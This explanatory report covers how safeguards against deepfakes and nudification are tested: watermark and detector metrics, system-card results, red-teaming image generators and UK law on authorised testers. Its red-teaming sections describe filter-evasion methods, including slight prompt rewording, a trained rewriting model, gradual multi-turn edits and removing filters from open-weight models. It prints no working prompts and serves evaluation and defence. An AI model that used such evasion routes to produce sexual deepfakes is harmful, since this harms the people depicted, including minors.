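# Testing Safeguards Against Synthetic Media Misuse

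## Safeguards against synthetic media misuse and what it means for one to work

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that AI has made or altered. Many uses are harmless, including film effects, satire and replacement voices for people who have lost their own to illness. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Some regulators define the word more broadly. The European Union's AI Act, for example, also includes realistic scenes of places and events, so two counts of deepfakes may not cover the same material. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, reveal or remove harmful synthetic media. Companies and governments have introduced many safeguards since 2017, but it is much less clear which of them work, partly because a safeguard can work in one sense and fail in another.

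### The main misuses

Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences* (2024), a discussion paper from Britain's communications regulator, divides harmful deepfakes into those that demean, those that defraud and those that disinform.

The demeaning kind is mostly non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning nude or sexual images of a person made or shared without their consent. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how Reddit users ran a face-swapping model in December 2017 to produce dozens of nude pictures of women celebrities. Early models took technical skill to use, but someone with a "nudifier" app now needs only one yearbook photo and a few minutes. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them.

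When the person shown is under 18, the image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is a crime to produce or possess in most countries. Some children make these images of their classmates with nudifier apps. A child-safety worker quoted in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) described new images of victims who were abused years ago, which the worker considered worse.

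Fraudsters use cloned voices and faces to impersonate people their targets trust. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) recounts how, in January 2024, fraudsters filled a video conference with AI-generated participants and got the engineering firm Arup to transfer $25 million. Political deception targets many people at once, as with the fake recording in which London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, seemed to disparage Armistice Day parades. Convincing fakes also let politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fake, a side effect known as the "liar's dividend."

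### Where each safeguard acts

Suppose a woman posts a holiday photograph, and a man who knows her wants to use it to make a nude picture of her to pass around. Somebody could step in at several points before the harm occurs.

The woman herself can apply the earliest safeguard, protective image noise. These faint changes to the photo should make AI tools fail to edit it. She has to add the noise before posting the photo, and it does not protect copies already online.

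The developer of the image generator acts next, often a year or more before the man types anything. Developers can filter sexual images out of the training data so that the model learns less about producing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as an emerging and effective way to make NCII harder to produce. Filtering also matters for CSAM, since researchers in 2023 found hundreds of abuse images in an open dataset used to train popular image models. However, Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still generate CSAM after filtering.

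When a user requests an image, a prompt filter can reject the wording, and an output filter can inspect the picture and withhold it. Ofcom notes the advantage of stopping an image at this stage, which is far easier than finding copies later. But users can sometimes get past these filters. Microsoft's image tool had a filter against public figures, yet in early 2024 users made sexual images of Taylor Swift with it by slightly changing the wording of their prompts. A filter also works only on the product it is built into. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and can switch off its filters. Ding and colleagues cite a count of almost 35,000 "deepfake" variants of such models on developer platforms, most of them sexual.

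If the generator does produce the picture, it can mark it with a watermark or provenance metadata. A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels. Provenance metadata is signed information attached to the file that records how the file was made; the main standard is C2PA, also called Content Credentials. Metadata can carry more detail than a watermark but is easily removed, often by accident when a service re-encodes the file. Both marks give information to anyone who checks for them later, but neither prevents misuse.

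When the man uploads the picture, the social media platform can check it for a mark. If there is none, the platform can run a detector, software that uses traces in a file to score how likely it is to be synthetic. A detector works on images from any source but gives only an estimate, whereas reading a watermark establishes whether a particular generator made the image. The platform may attach a visible label based on either result. It may also show a context annotation, a note on whether the content is accurate or misleading, which Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences 2* (2025) treats as a separate measure from the label.

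Takedown comes after that, when somebody reports the image or the platform matches it against a hash list, a set of digital fingerprints of images already known to be abusive. A newly generated image is not on any list until someone finds it. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms since May 2026 to remove reported intimate images, real or AI-made, within 48 hours.

In principle, the law can punish a man who makes an intimate deepfake, require the platform that hosts it to act, or ban the tool he used. In practice, legislators have mostly targeted the man. Of 63 American state laws on intimate deepfakes that Ding and colleagues read, only five explicitly addressed technology companies or their products, though Minnesota has since banned nudification services. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generators to put machine-readable marks on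 their output (systems already on the market had four more months to comply) and professional users to disclose deepfakes. It exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, which would probably include the man.

Safeguards can also be applied at other points. Ding and colleagues map eleven categories of technology behind AI-made non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), including search engines, app stores, hosting companies and payment processors.

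### The basic measures

Tests of these safeguards report their results in a small number of measures, and each is easy to misread.

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what tools and access they have. The attacker might be a teenager with a phone app and no technical skill, or an engineer running an open-weight model at home. A prompt filter may work well against the teenager but is irrelevant to the engineer, so a test result has no definite meaning without a threat model.

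Attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that yield the forbidden output. If testers make 200 attempts on a generator and 12 succeed, the rate is 6%. An attacker who can retry freely has a higher chance than this of succeeding at least once, because the rate is per attempt.

Over-refusal means blocking legitimate requests, such as a cartoonist's request for a satirical picture of a prime minister. A generator that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so attack success and over-refusal rates should be reported together.

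A detector gives each file a score and calls the file synthetic if the score is above a threshold. Suppose it gives three fakes the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three genuine photographs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches two of the three fakes but also flags one genuine photograph. Its false positive rate, the share of genuine files wrongly called synthetic, is then one in three. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false positive and still catches two fakes. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three fakes but brings back the false positive.

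AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine file, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The six files make nine pairs of one fake and one genuine photograph, and the fake scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is useful for comparing detectors, but a platform can learn little from it about how many of its users it will wrongly accuse, particularly where fakes are rare among the files it checks.

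### Three claims about one watermark

When people say a safeguard works, they may mean that it functions in a laboratory, functions as deployed, or reduces harm. A watermark, for example, can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

SynthID is an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind that Google puts on all of its AI-generated images. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) tested a version available to partner companies. They watermarked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 common transformations, singly and in combination, covering colour, noise, overlays, image quality and geometry. They set the detection threshold so that only 0.1% of unmarked images would trigger a false alarm. With every transformation at its harshest setting, the software still detected the watermark 99.72% of the time, compared with about 83% for the best of seven rival methods. This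 is about as good as laboratory results get, but the figures cover only everyday handling of images, not deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) tested how real platforms handle such marks. On 21 September 2026, the researchers uploaded 17 images and videos from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, wherever the platform accepted the format. Fifteen of the 17 files carried a machine-readable sign of AI origin. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads. An image from ChatGPT carried both a SynthID watermark and valid C2PA metadata. Instagram and X labelled it, but TikTok did not, although its published policy lists C2PA metadata among the things it checks. Every platform labelled the files from Google's Gemini. When the researchers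 downloaded their posts again, most of the metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still find their signals. The watermarks had therefore worked as well as the laboratory test suggested they would, but some platforms either did not read them or did not act on them.

The test pictures showed a person walking down a street, because researchers can hardly upload abusive images. The result carries over to abusive images only if platforms treat the marks in both kinds of image the same way. That seems likely for automatic labelling, but less likely for any human review that follows.

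If the platform never reads the watermark on the woman's picture, the watermark does nothing for her. Even if the platform reads it and labels the picture as fake, she may be no better off. Ofcom considers proving a deepfake false less effective against sexual and demeaning deepfakes than against fraud or disinformation, and accounts from those affected support this. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) reports that women faced blame and social sanction even when people knew the content was fake. In *There is nothing fake about the harm*, a study of victims' experiences, part of the distress came from having to show that the images were artificial. A label would help by lifting some of that burden, but it would not undo the harm of making the picture. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) identifies one such harm, the violation of sexual privacy,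 which occurs when the image is generated, before anyone has shared it.

The case for labels is stronger against fraud and political deception, where the harm depends on somebody believing the fake, but the measured effects are modest. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people correctly identified from 10.7% to 21.6%. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* also found a modest effect, although its participants saw the warning by itself for at least five seconds before the video began. A small tag beside a moving feed is easier to miss. According to Ofcom research reported by the trade outlet IBC, 85% of adults support AI labels, but only 34% have ever seen one.

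A strong laboratory result can matter little in practice. In a hypothetical example, half of all abusive images come from generators that add a watermark, 99.7% of those watermarks survive posting, and platforms label 60% of the files with a surviving watermark. About 30% of abusive images then end up with a label (0.5 × 0.997 × 0.6). A watermark that always survived posting would raise that share by only about 0.1 percentage points, while labelling every file with a surviving watermark would raise it by about 20. Neither change would affect the half that never had a watermark, and anyone who wants to avoid watermarks can use a generator that doesn't add them.

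### Which evidence bears on which claim

| Kind of evidence | Claim it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (trying on purpose to get forbidden output) | Functions in a laboratory; functions as deployed, if testers use the public product | How many people attempt the misuse, and where they go when refused |
| Benchmark test of a detector | Functions in a laboratory | Performance on files in real circulation |
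| Robustness test of a watermark, metadata or image noise | Functions in a laboratory | Whether anyone checks for the mark or uses the noise |
| Field audit (submitting known content to a live service) | Functions as deployed | Whether the label or removal helped anyone |
| Count of misuse on a live platform | Reduces harm, but only with a comparison over time or between places | What caused any change |
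| Estimate of uplift (misuse a tool adds beyond what would have happened without it) | Reduces harm, by showing how much blocking the tool could prevent | Whether a given safeguard does block it |
| Natural experiment (a law or closure that affects some people or sites and not others) | Reduces harm | Whether something else changed at the same time |

A failure on one test in this table predicts the results of the others more reliably than a success does. If compression destroys a watermark in the laboratory, no platform will be able to read it afterwards, and a field audit would be a waste of effort. Filters are an exception, because one that a patient expert can bypass may still stop most of the casual users who cause a school's problem. A failed red-team test therefore has to be checked against its threat model before anyone concludes that the filter is useless.

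A safeguard that succeeds at one step still has to be tested at the next, and fewer tests exist for the steps closer to harm. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a review of the field, still called for evaluation under real-world conditions. Ding and colleagues add that existing measures target different technologies and use inconsistent terms, so even completed evaluations may be hard to compare. Most of the evidence on harm comes from databases of reported incidents rather than systematic measurement, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Firms hide frauds out of embarrassment, and many victims of sexual deepfakes stay silent because going to the authorities seems useless or risky. Raw counts are therefore an unreliable test of a safeguard. For example, a takedown law that makes reporting easier could increase the number of reported cases while abuse declines.

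## Red-teaming image, video and voice generators

Developers try to get forbidden output from a generator before they release it, and outside researchers and journalists do the same afterwards, usually with less access. Most of these red-teaming exercises produce an attack success rate, which depends on the generator but also on who tried, how often, with which requests, and who judged the results.

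### From policy to retest

A red-teaming exercise starts from a written policy, because testers need to know what counts as a failure. A rule against "harmful images" is too vague to test. A rule against sexual images of real people without their consent is better, though testers still have to decide whether it covers a swimsuit picture, or a face that resembles an actress by accident. A rule for a voice generator might forbid copying someone's voice without permission, and somebody then has to decide how close an imitation must be to break it.

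Testers next define the threat model, which determines how hard they try. Imitating a teenager with a phone means making plain requests and retrying a few times, while imitating a determined attacker may take hundreds of attempts and software that rewrites failed requests. They then write the test requests, which should include harmless ones that resemble harmful ones so that the test can measure over-refusal. Some categories, such as CSAM, need substitutes because testers cannot lawfully try to produce the material.

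Experts can make the attempts by hand, which is better for finding unforeseen weaknesses, or a program can search for requests that work, which is better for measuring how common a weakness is. OpenAI combined the two for Sora 2, which generates video with synchronised sound. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), outside testers tried to obtain sexual, violent, extremist and other banned material and to get round the filters. OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts from red-teaming through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacked the usual training to refuse. It graded the resulting videos and turned them into an automated test of the filters. OpenAI (2025) had already turned thousands of manual attempts into automated tests for the image generator in GPT-4o.

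Someone then has to judge the outputs. Jin, Weng and colleagues' *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark of attacks on image generators, counts an attack as successful only if it meets four conditions. The rewritten request must pass the prompt filter, the picture must pass the image filter, a separate judge must find the picture harmful, and the picture must match what the attacker originally wanted. Without the last condition, a tester could count an attack as successful when the request passed only because rewriting had removed its harmful meaning.

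After the developer fixes the weaknesses, the testers try again. For Sora 2, the fixes included changes to prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds. A retest needs new variations as well as the original requests, because small changes in wording can get past a fix. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the British security firm Mindgard got violent and sexual images from ChatGPT by slightly altering a widely used joke prompt. OpenAI blocked such requests, but the researchers told the BBC that further small changes still worked, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*.

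Small retests can also mislead. The security company Malwarebytes describes a test in which xAI's Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, and five days later for 29 of 43. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

### What OpenAI publishes about its generators

Developers often publish their results in a "system card", a document that accompanies a release. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) is unusually easy to check because it gives counts as well as percentages. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to elicit forbidden images and ran them in the product's standard mode and in a "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request before generating an image. It repeated the prompts in thinking mode because the first run yielded too few violations to measure the filters. An automated grader used the consensus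 of ten judgements to decide whether an image broke the policy.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image filter | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt filter | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Of these, missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
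| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

OpenAI emphasises the last row, which it reports as 99.1% and 99.2% safe outputs. By that measure the two modes are about equally safe. In thinking mode, the model often turns a harmful request into a harmless picture, so the filters have less to catch, but they miss three times as large a share of the remaining harmful pictures as they do in the other mode. If someone stopped the model from softening requests, the filters in thinking mode would offer weaker protection than these figures suggest.

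Adding the prompt filter to the image filter helps a great deal, but slightly less than it would if the two failed independently. In standard mode, the image filter missed 87 violating images. The prompt filter caught 60 of these, or 69%, compared with 77% of violating images overall.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reported that two newer models showed users an unsafe image for 1.09% and 1.41% of another set of adversarial prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the test does not establish that the newer models let through fewer unsafe images. For the model with the lower overall rate, the rate ranged from zero for extremism to 2.86% for requests about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. Its rate for sexual requests was 0.52%, mostly because the filters blocked 89.1% of those prompts; another 10.4%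 led to a safe picture.

Neither of these image cards gives an over-refusal rate, so readers cannot tell how many legitimate requests OpenAI blocks to keep the unsafe rate near 1%. The Sora 2 card gives both figures. Its filters stopped 96.0% of unsafe sexual videos that did not use a real person's likeness and let through 96.2% of the harmless videos tested alongside them. For videos with a real person's likeness, the figures were 98.4% and 97.6%. The filters stopped the highest share of unsafe videos in the self-harm category, 99.7%, but also blocked the highest share of harmless ones there, 5.4%. The card omits the number of prompts in each category.

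OpenAI tested Sora's output filters on videos from a model that did not refuse, so the closest Images 2.0 figure to Sora's 96% is the 96.1% of violating images that its filters caught. The gap between Sora's 96% and the 99.1% for Images 2.0 is not evidence that video is less safe.

The Sora 2 card has no separate result for voices. OpenAI says in *Launching Sora responsibly* that it scans transcripts of generated speech for violations, but concedes that perfect protection for audio is difficult. A transcript can reveal a threat or a slur, but it cannot show whether the voice imitates a real person, which is what matters most for fraud. At launch, Sora 2 was meant to block videos of real people unless they had opted in, but the card does not report how often the block failed.

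### Academic tests of filters and models

Outside researchers cannot usually see a developer's filters separately from the generator, but they can publish their methods and compare products from several companies.

In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that check finished images for nudity and other unsuitable content. They suspected that these classifiers relied too much on the harmless parts of a scene, so they generated 36,000 unsuitable images with varied surroundings and gave them to several classifiers, including general models such as GPT-4o and Gemini. Depending on the classifier, 4.1% to 36% of the nude and sexual images passed as acceptable.

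They then used those failures to train a language model that rewrites requests, which made evasion up to six times as likely. With DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI image generator, the original requests never produced an unsuitable image, but the rewritten ones did more than half the time. A test with a fixed list of plain requests would therefore have given it a perfect score. Sora and Google's Nano Banana and Veo 3 were also vulnerable to rewritten requests. Few casual users would train a model to rewrite their requests, but they could copy requests that someone else had found.

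Jin and colleagues examined the earlier stage, the filter on the text of a request. They collected 10,000 harmless prompts, mostly to see how often each filter would wrongly block one, and 5,750 harmful or adversarial ones. These are some of the results:

| Prompt filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden words | 15.6% | 1.6% | 0.57 |
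| OpenAI's moderation service | 43.8% | 0.1% | 0.93 |
| Google's moderation service | 75.9% | 9.6% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge | 84.0% | 13.8% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge | 90.8% | 54.8% | 0.68 |

GPT-4o caught the largest share of harmful prompts, but it also blocked more than half of the harmless ones, which would make it useless as a filter. OpenAI's moderation service missed most harmful prompts but had the highest AUC in the table. It was good at scoring harmful prompts above harmless ones, but its threshold was set to avoid false alarms.

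*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of image generator. Diffusion models make a picture by removing random noise step by step, and they often handle complicated wording poorly. Multimodal language models process language and images in one system and interpret requests better. The researchers gave 1,184 prompts to two diffusion models and five multimodal models, with all external filters switched off, and generated ten images per prompt from each model, 82,880 in total.

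The multimodal models generally produced more unsafe images than the diffusion models. On one set of long, descriptive prompts, the diffusion models averaged 20% and 28%, while the multimodal models ranged from 30% to 61%. After looking at the images, Leng and colleagues attributed the gap to the diffusion models' trouble following complicated prompts, rather than to less careful work by the multimodal models' developers. In a follow-up with 50 complicated prompts, the two diffusion models produced garbled images for 80% and 66% of the unsafe requests, and almost as often for harmless versions of the same requests. The worst multimodal model did so 4.5% of the time. The automated judge marked 99.4% of the garbled images from unsafe requests as safe. When the researchers translated the long prompts into Chinese, the diffusion models scored zero for unsafe images because they could not follow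 the language.

A generator that can't follow a request protects against it only until the user simplifies the wording or the developer improves the model. Testers could avoid mistaking this inability for a safeguard by reporting garbled pictures separately. For example, if 80% of a model's pictures are garbled and another 10% are unsafe, half of its usable pictures are unsafe.

### Real requests on Hugging Face

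Researchers usually write the test requests themselves or take them from old collections, so it is hard to know whether they resemble what people ask for. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected real requests for *Unmoderated by Design*, their study of Hugging Face for the watchdog AI Forensics. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and anyone can try them through free browser apps called Spaces. WIRED covered the study on 28 July 2026 in *Hugging Face Has a Deepfake Nudes Problem*. Two days later, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) released a letter that cited the findings as grounds for asking what the company was doing to protect women and children.

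The researchers used a language model to review the code of the most popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any check on outputs, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures. The researchers then prompted the models behind the top image-editing Spaces, in a single plain sentence, to undress a woman in an AI-generated photograph. Seven of the nine models complied. Since this required no conventional attack, a more elaborate test would have added little.

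To find out what users wanted, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages. An AI model classified them, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The model labelled 73% as sexual, and 83% of those, or about 61% of all requests, were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. Of the sexual requests, 6.7%, or roughly 50, targeted a minor.

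Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual, but this may be too confident. They deliberately recorded nothing that identified users, so a few people who reworded their requests after an error message could account for many of the requests. It is also unclear how many of the pictures showed real people. Still, the requests show that a realistic test for this kind of service should contain many plain requests about ordinary women, because celebrities and other recognisable people made up only 3.6%.

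### Repeated attempts and tests without failures

A low success rate protects poorly against someone who can keep trying. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, it fails with probability 1 − r. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With r = 2%, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 10 attempts, 51% after 35 and 95% after 149. At the 1.09% rate OpenAI measured for the better Images 2.5 model, an attacker drawing requests at random from a similar set would need 274 attempts to reach 95%.

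Real attempts are rarely independent. An average success rate of 2% could mean that every request works one time in fifty, or that one request in fifty always works and the rest never do. Repeating the same request helps an attacker only in the first case, while trying new ones helps in both. Attackers also learn from refusals, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. But a developer can suspend an account after several suspicious requests. A success rate per attempt doesn't measure this protection, which may matter more than a small improvement in the filter.

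Retrying also changes how partial successes should be counted. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* describes a manual test of 155 face-swapping apps by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown. They found that 109 apps, or 70%, could make non-consensual nude images. They rated another 16 "partially safe" because these refused some attempts but not all. That rating is fair for a user who gives up after one refusal, but a user who retries could also make such images with those 16 apps, which raises the share to 81%.

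A safeguard that blocks every attack in a test may still let some through in use. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The test therefore rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it cannot rule out 1% itself, which would mean 10,000 successes in a million such requests. The 95% upper limit after n attempts without a success is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million attempts.

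The Images 2.5 card reports a rate of zero for extremism, but the percentages in that category are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts. If the set did contain 39 prompts, the true rate for similar prompts could still be as high as 7.4%.

These limits matter because so many people use these tools. People now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one in 100,000 of those came from a request like those in a red-team test, that would be 40,000 images a week, and a 1% failure rate would let 400 through.

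### Why success rates from different studies do not compare

The number of attempts alone can greatly change a result. Leng and colleagues made ten images for each prompt and reported the share that was unsafe. Other researchers might count a prompt as successful if any of its ten images is unsafe. For a generator with a 10% chance of failure per image, the first method gives 10% and the second about 65%.

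The choice of requests matters as much. When Jin and colleagues had people relabel I2P, a widely used collection of supposedly harmful prompts, they marked 36.3% as harmless or irrelevant. Only 122 of its 4,703 prompts were sexual. A generator could do well on I2P without its filters being tested on much of the material they were built to stop.

Errors by the judge are harder to notice. When violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber them even if the judge wrongly flags only a small share of acceptable images. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images, of which 10 break the policy. A judge that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990 will report about 29 violations, nearly three times the true number.

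A grader can also make a generator look too safe. OpenAI's use of ten judgements per image should remove many random errors, but it cannot remove a mistake that the grader makes every time. This is a particular problem if the grader and the filter have similar blind spots, because the grader is then likely to pass the unsafe images that the filter missed, and those failures are not counted. The concern is practical, since the classifiers in Xie and colleagues' study missed up to 36% of sexual images. Human review of a random sample, including images that the grader passed, would show how large the error is.

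Developers change hosted products without notice. A success rate measured in March may describe filters that no longer exist by June, and outside researchers often cannot tell. Even one company's own results can vary between tests. Images 2.0 showed unsafe images for 0.9% of prompts in OpenAI's April test and 1.64% in the September test. OpenAI does not say in the cards whether the prompts, the grader or the filters had changed in between.

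For these reasons, a comparison is much more useful when one team tests several generators in the same week with the same requests, number of attempts and judge. Even then, somebody should look at the images, as the garbled pictures showed.

### Gradual edits

Most of these tests treat each request separately, but people often edit a picture over several turns. A user can start with an acceptable photograph and ask for a series of small changes, as some Grok users did on X. No single request has to look alarming. Malwarebytes describes how Mindgard used this approach on ChatGPT in February 2026, first getting the model to allow mild nudity, then reaching more explicit images in a few steps, and finally adding the faces of public figures.

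A filter on the finished picture can block an explicit image however the user arrived at it. It is less effective at enforcing rules that depend on consent. A picture of an unknown adult in underwear may be allowed if the person is fictional but forbidden if the user started from a photograph of a classmate. To tell the difference, the system has to keep track of what the user started from.

In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), OpenAI says its newer generator edits more reliably over multiple turns, but the matching system card reports results by prompt and gives no separate figure for longer conversations. The card does describe a safeguard that analyses uploaded images and prompts together to find malicious edits. OpenAI already runs multi-turn tests on its chat models, as *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) shows, so a similar test for images seems feasible.

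### Hosted services and open-weight models

A test of a hosted service measures the model together with its filters, account bans and usage limits. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave those safeguards out. The Images 2.0 results give an idea of the difference filters make. In standard mode, 22% of the adversarial prompts led to a forbidden image before filtering, and 0.9% did afterwards. Without its filters, the model would therefore have been about 25 times as likely to give an attacker a forbidden image, and retraining could have raised that further.

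Retraining is common. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), which counted almost 35,000 deepfake variants, found that users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Most of the variants were on the model-sharing site Civitai, which later committed to removing all deepfakes of identifiable people, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. Removal makes the variants harder to find but does not affect copies people already have.

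Testers of an open-weight model therefore need to find out what it can produce with the filters off and how much effort it takes to retrain it. Platforms that host such models can test more directly. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically checks whether a Space, an app hosted on Hugging Face, can make non-consensual intimate images. Hugging Face could run such a check on every public Space, including those whose creators added no safeguards.

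### The case for withholding details

Developers have good reasons for rarely publishing the prompts that defeated their filters. Until the developer fixes the weakness, even unskilled people can use a working prompt, and it may work on a competitor's product for longer. Publishing exact thresholds and blocklists would help attackers find content that falls just outside them. The BBC also withheld Mindgard's prompt. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images* that better protections often lead to new methods of evasion, so old details may not be safe to release even after a fix.

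Secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the test or judging whether the requests were difficult. Bouchaud and Semenzin also had to decide whether to publish. They worried that their study would lead more people to the tools, but went ahead because users were already finding them in large numbers. They told Hugging Face about the results before publishing.

Developers have a strong case for withholding prompts and filter settings, but a weak one for withholding much else that the cards omit. An attacker gains little from knowing how many prompts a category contained, how often the grader disagreed with people, or how many harmless requests the filters blocked. OpenAI disclosed more in November 2026, when it released a card for a CSAM classifier with sections on stored test data, live traffic and performance across demographic groups. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for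 Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) describes this openness as rare in that field. Developers who do not want to publish their prompts could let independent testers examine them in confidence and report the error rates.

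## Testing for outputs that are illegal or harmful to produce

A red-team test succeeds when it produces the output that a safeguard should prevent. Producing CSAM is a crime in most countries, even if the tester's purpose is to protect children. Producing NCII may wrong the person shown even if nobody else sees the image, and it may also be illegal. In England and Wales, it is an offence to create or request a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent.

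Developers who avoid these tests cannot tell when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked, according to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). Most developers have relied on what the UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* calls "indirect and imperfect methods". Britain has responded by trying to make direct testing lawful for a few approved organisations. Researchers elsewhere mostly test a harmless substitute and use the result to draw conclusions about the harmful case.

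### Britain's power to authorise testers

In November 2025 the UK government announced a plan to let approved organisations test whether AI models can produce CSAM, extreme pornography and NCII (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025). Possible testers included AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and gets them removed. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

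The plan became section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The section came into force on 29 June 2026. It allows the Secretary of State to write regulations that create the defence, and then to authorise particular people or organisations to rely on it. Parliament has to approve the regulations but not the individual authorisations. Without both the regulations and an authorisation, a British developer who generates CSAM as a test has no protection under this section.

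The power covers testing whether a system can create prohibited material and investigating whether somebody made or adapted a system for that purpose. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. They can also make a tester's breach of the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The UK government left these details to regulations because AI changes quickly and the list of suitable testers may change with it.

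Section 112 lists the offences to which a defence could apply, and so indicates how many laws a thorough test might break. One is sharing intimate images, which a tester might do by sending results to a colleague. Another is a new offence of making or adapting an image generator for CSAM, which was not yet in force in late August 2026. A tester could commit that offence by retraining an open-weight model to see whether its safeguards survive. The list also includes possessing a "paedophile manual", an offence that the Act will extend to guidance on creating abuse images. A tester's notes on which requests worked might count as such guidance.

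AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations. It is helping the Home Office design conditions that prevent leaks, set limits on testing and protect researchers' wellbeing. It also warns that testing a base model before release cannot fully prevent misuse, because offenders adapt models afterwards, especially open-weight models they run on their own computers.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

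Section 111 allows developers to apply to test but does not require them to. The children's charity NSPCC wanted developers to be required to test from the start, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The IWF has also called for compulsory evaluation of AI models, according to Police Professional's *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*.

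Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, tried to amend the bill in March 2026, calling the government's measure "permission, not obligation" (Hansard, *Report (2nd Day)*, 2026). Her amendment would have required online services, including generative AI, to assess the risk that people could use them to create CSAM. A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it and 14 days to agree on steps to reduce it. For providers outside the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on internet services, the maximum penalty would have been £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

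Lord Hanson objected that the amendment would duplicate the Online Safety Act and create legal uncertainty. He pointed to a government amendment, tabled that day, that would allow ministers to extend the Act to AI chatbots. That gave some support to Kidron's view that the existing law had a gap. She replied that officials could not tell her that the new power would cover generative models in general. The Lords rejected her amendment by 145 votes to 121.

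The Conservative spokesman, Lord Davies, asked what standard the assessments would have to meet, and what would happen if a company's assessment was superficial. The amendment did not require companies to try generating any material, so a company might have complied on paper without learning much about its model. Baroness Benjamin, who supported the amendment, wanted assessments to include red-teaming and audits of training data.

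The case for some kind of duty to test is still strong, because the developers most willing to volunteer are probably not the ones with the weakest safeguards. But developers could not comply with a duty to run the real test until the government had authorised testers. If it authorises only a few, most developers will have to send their models to one of them or use a harmless substitute for the test. Neither option would cover someone who retrains an open-weight model and shares it anonymously.

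### The legal position in the United States

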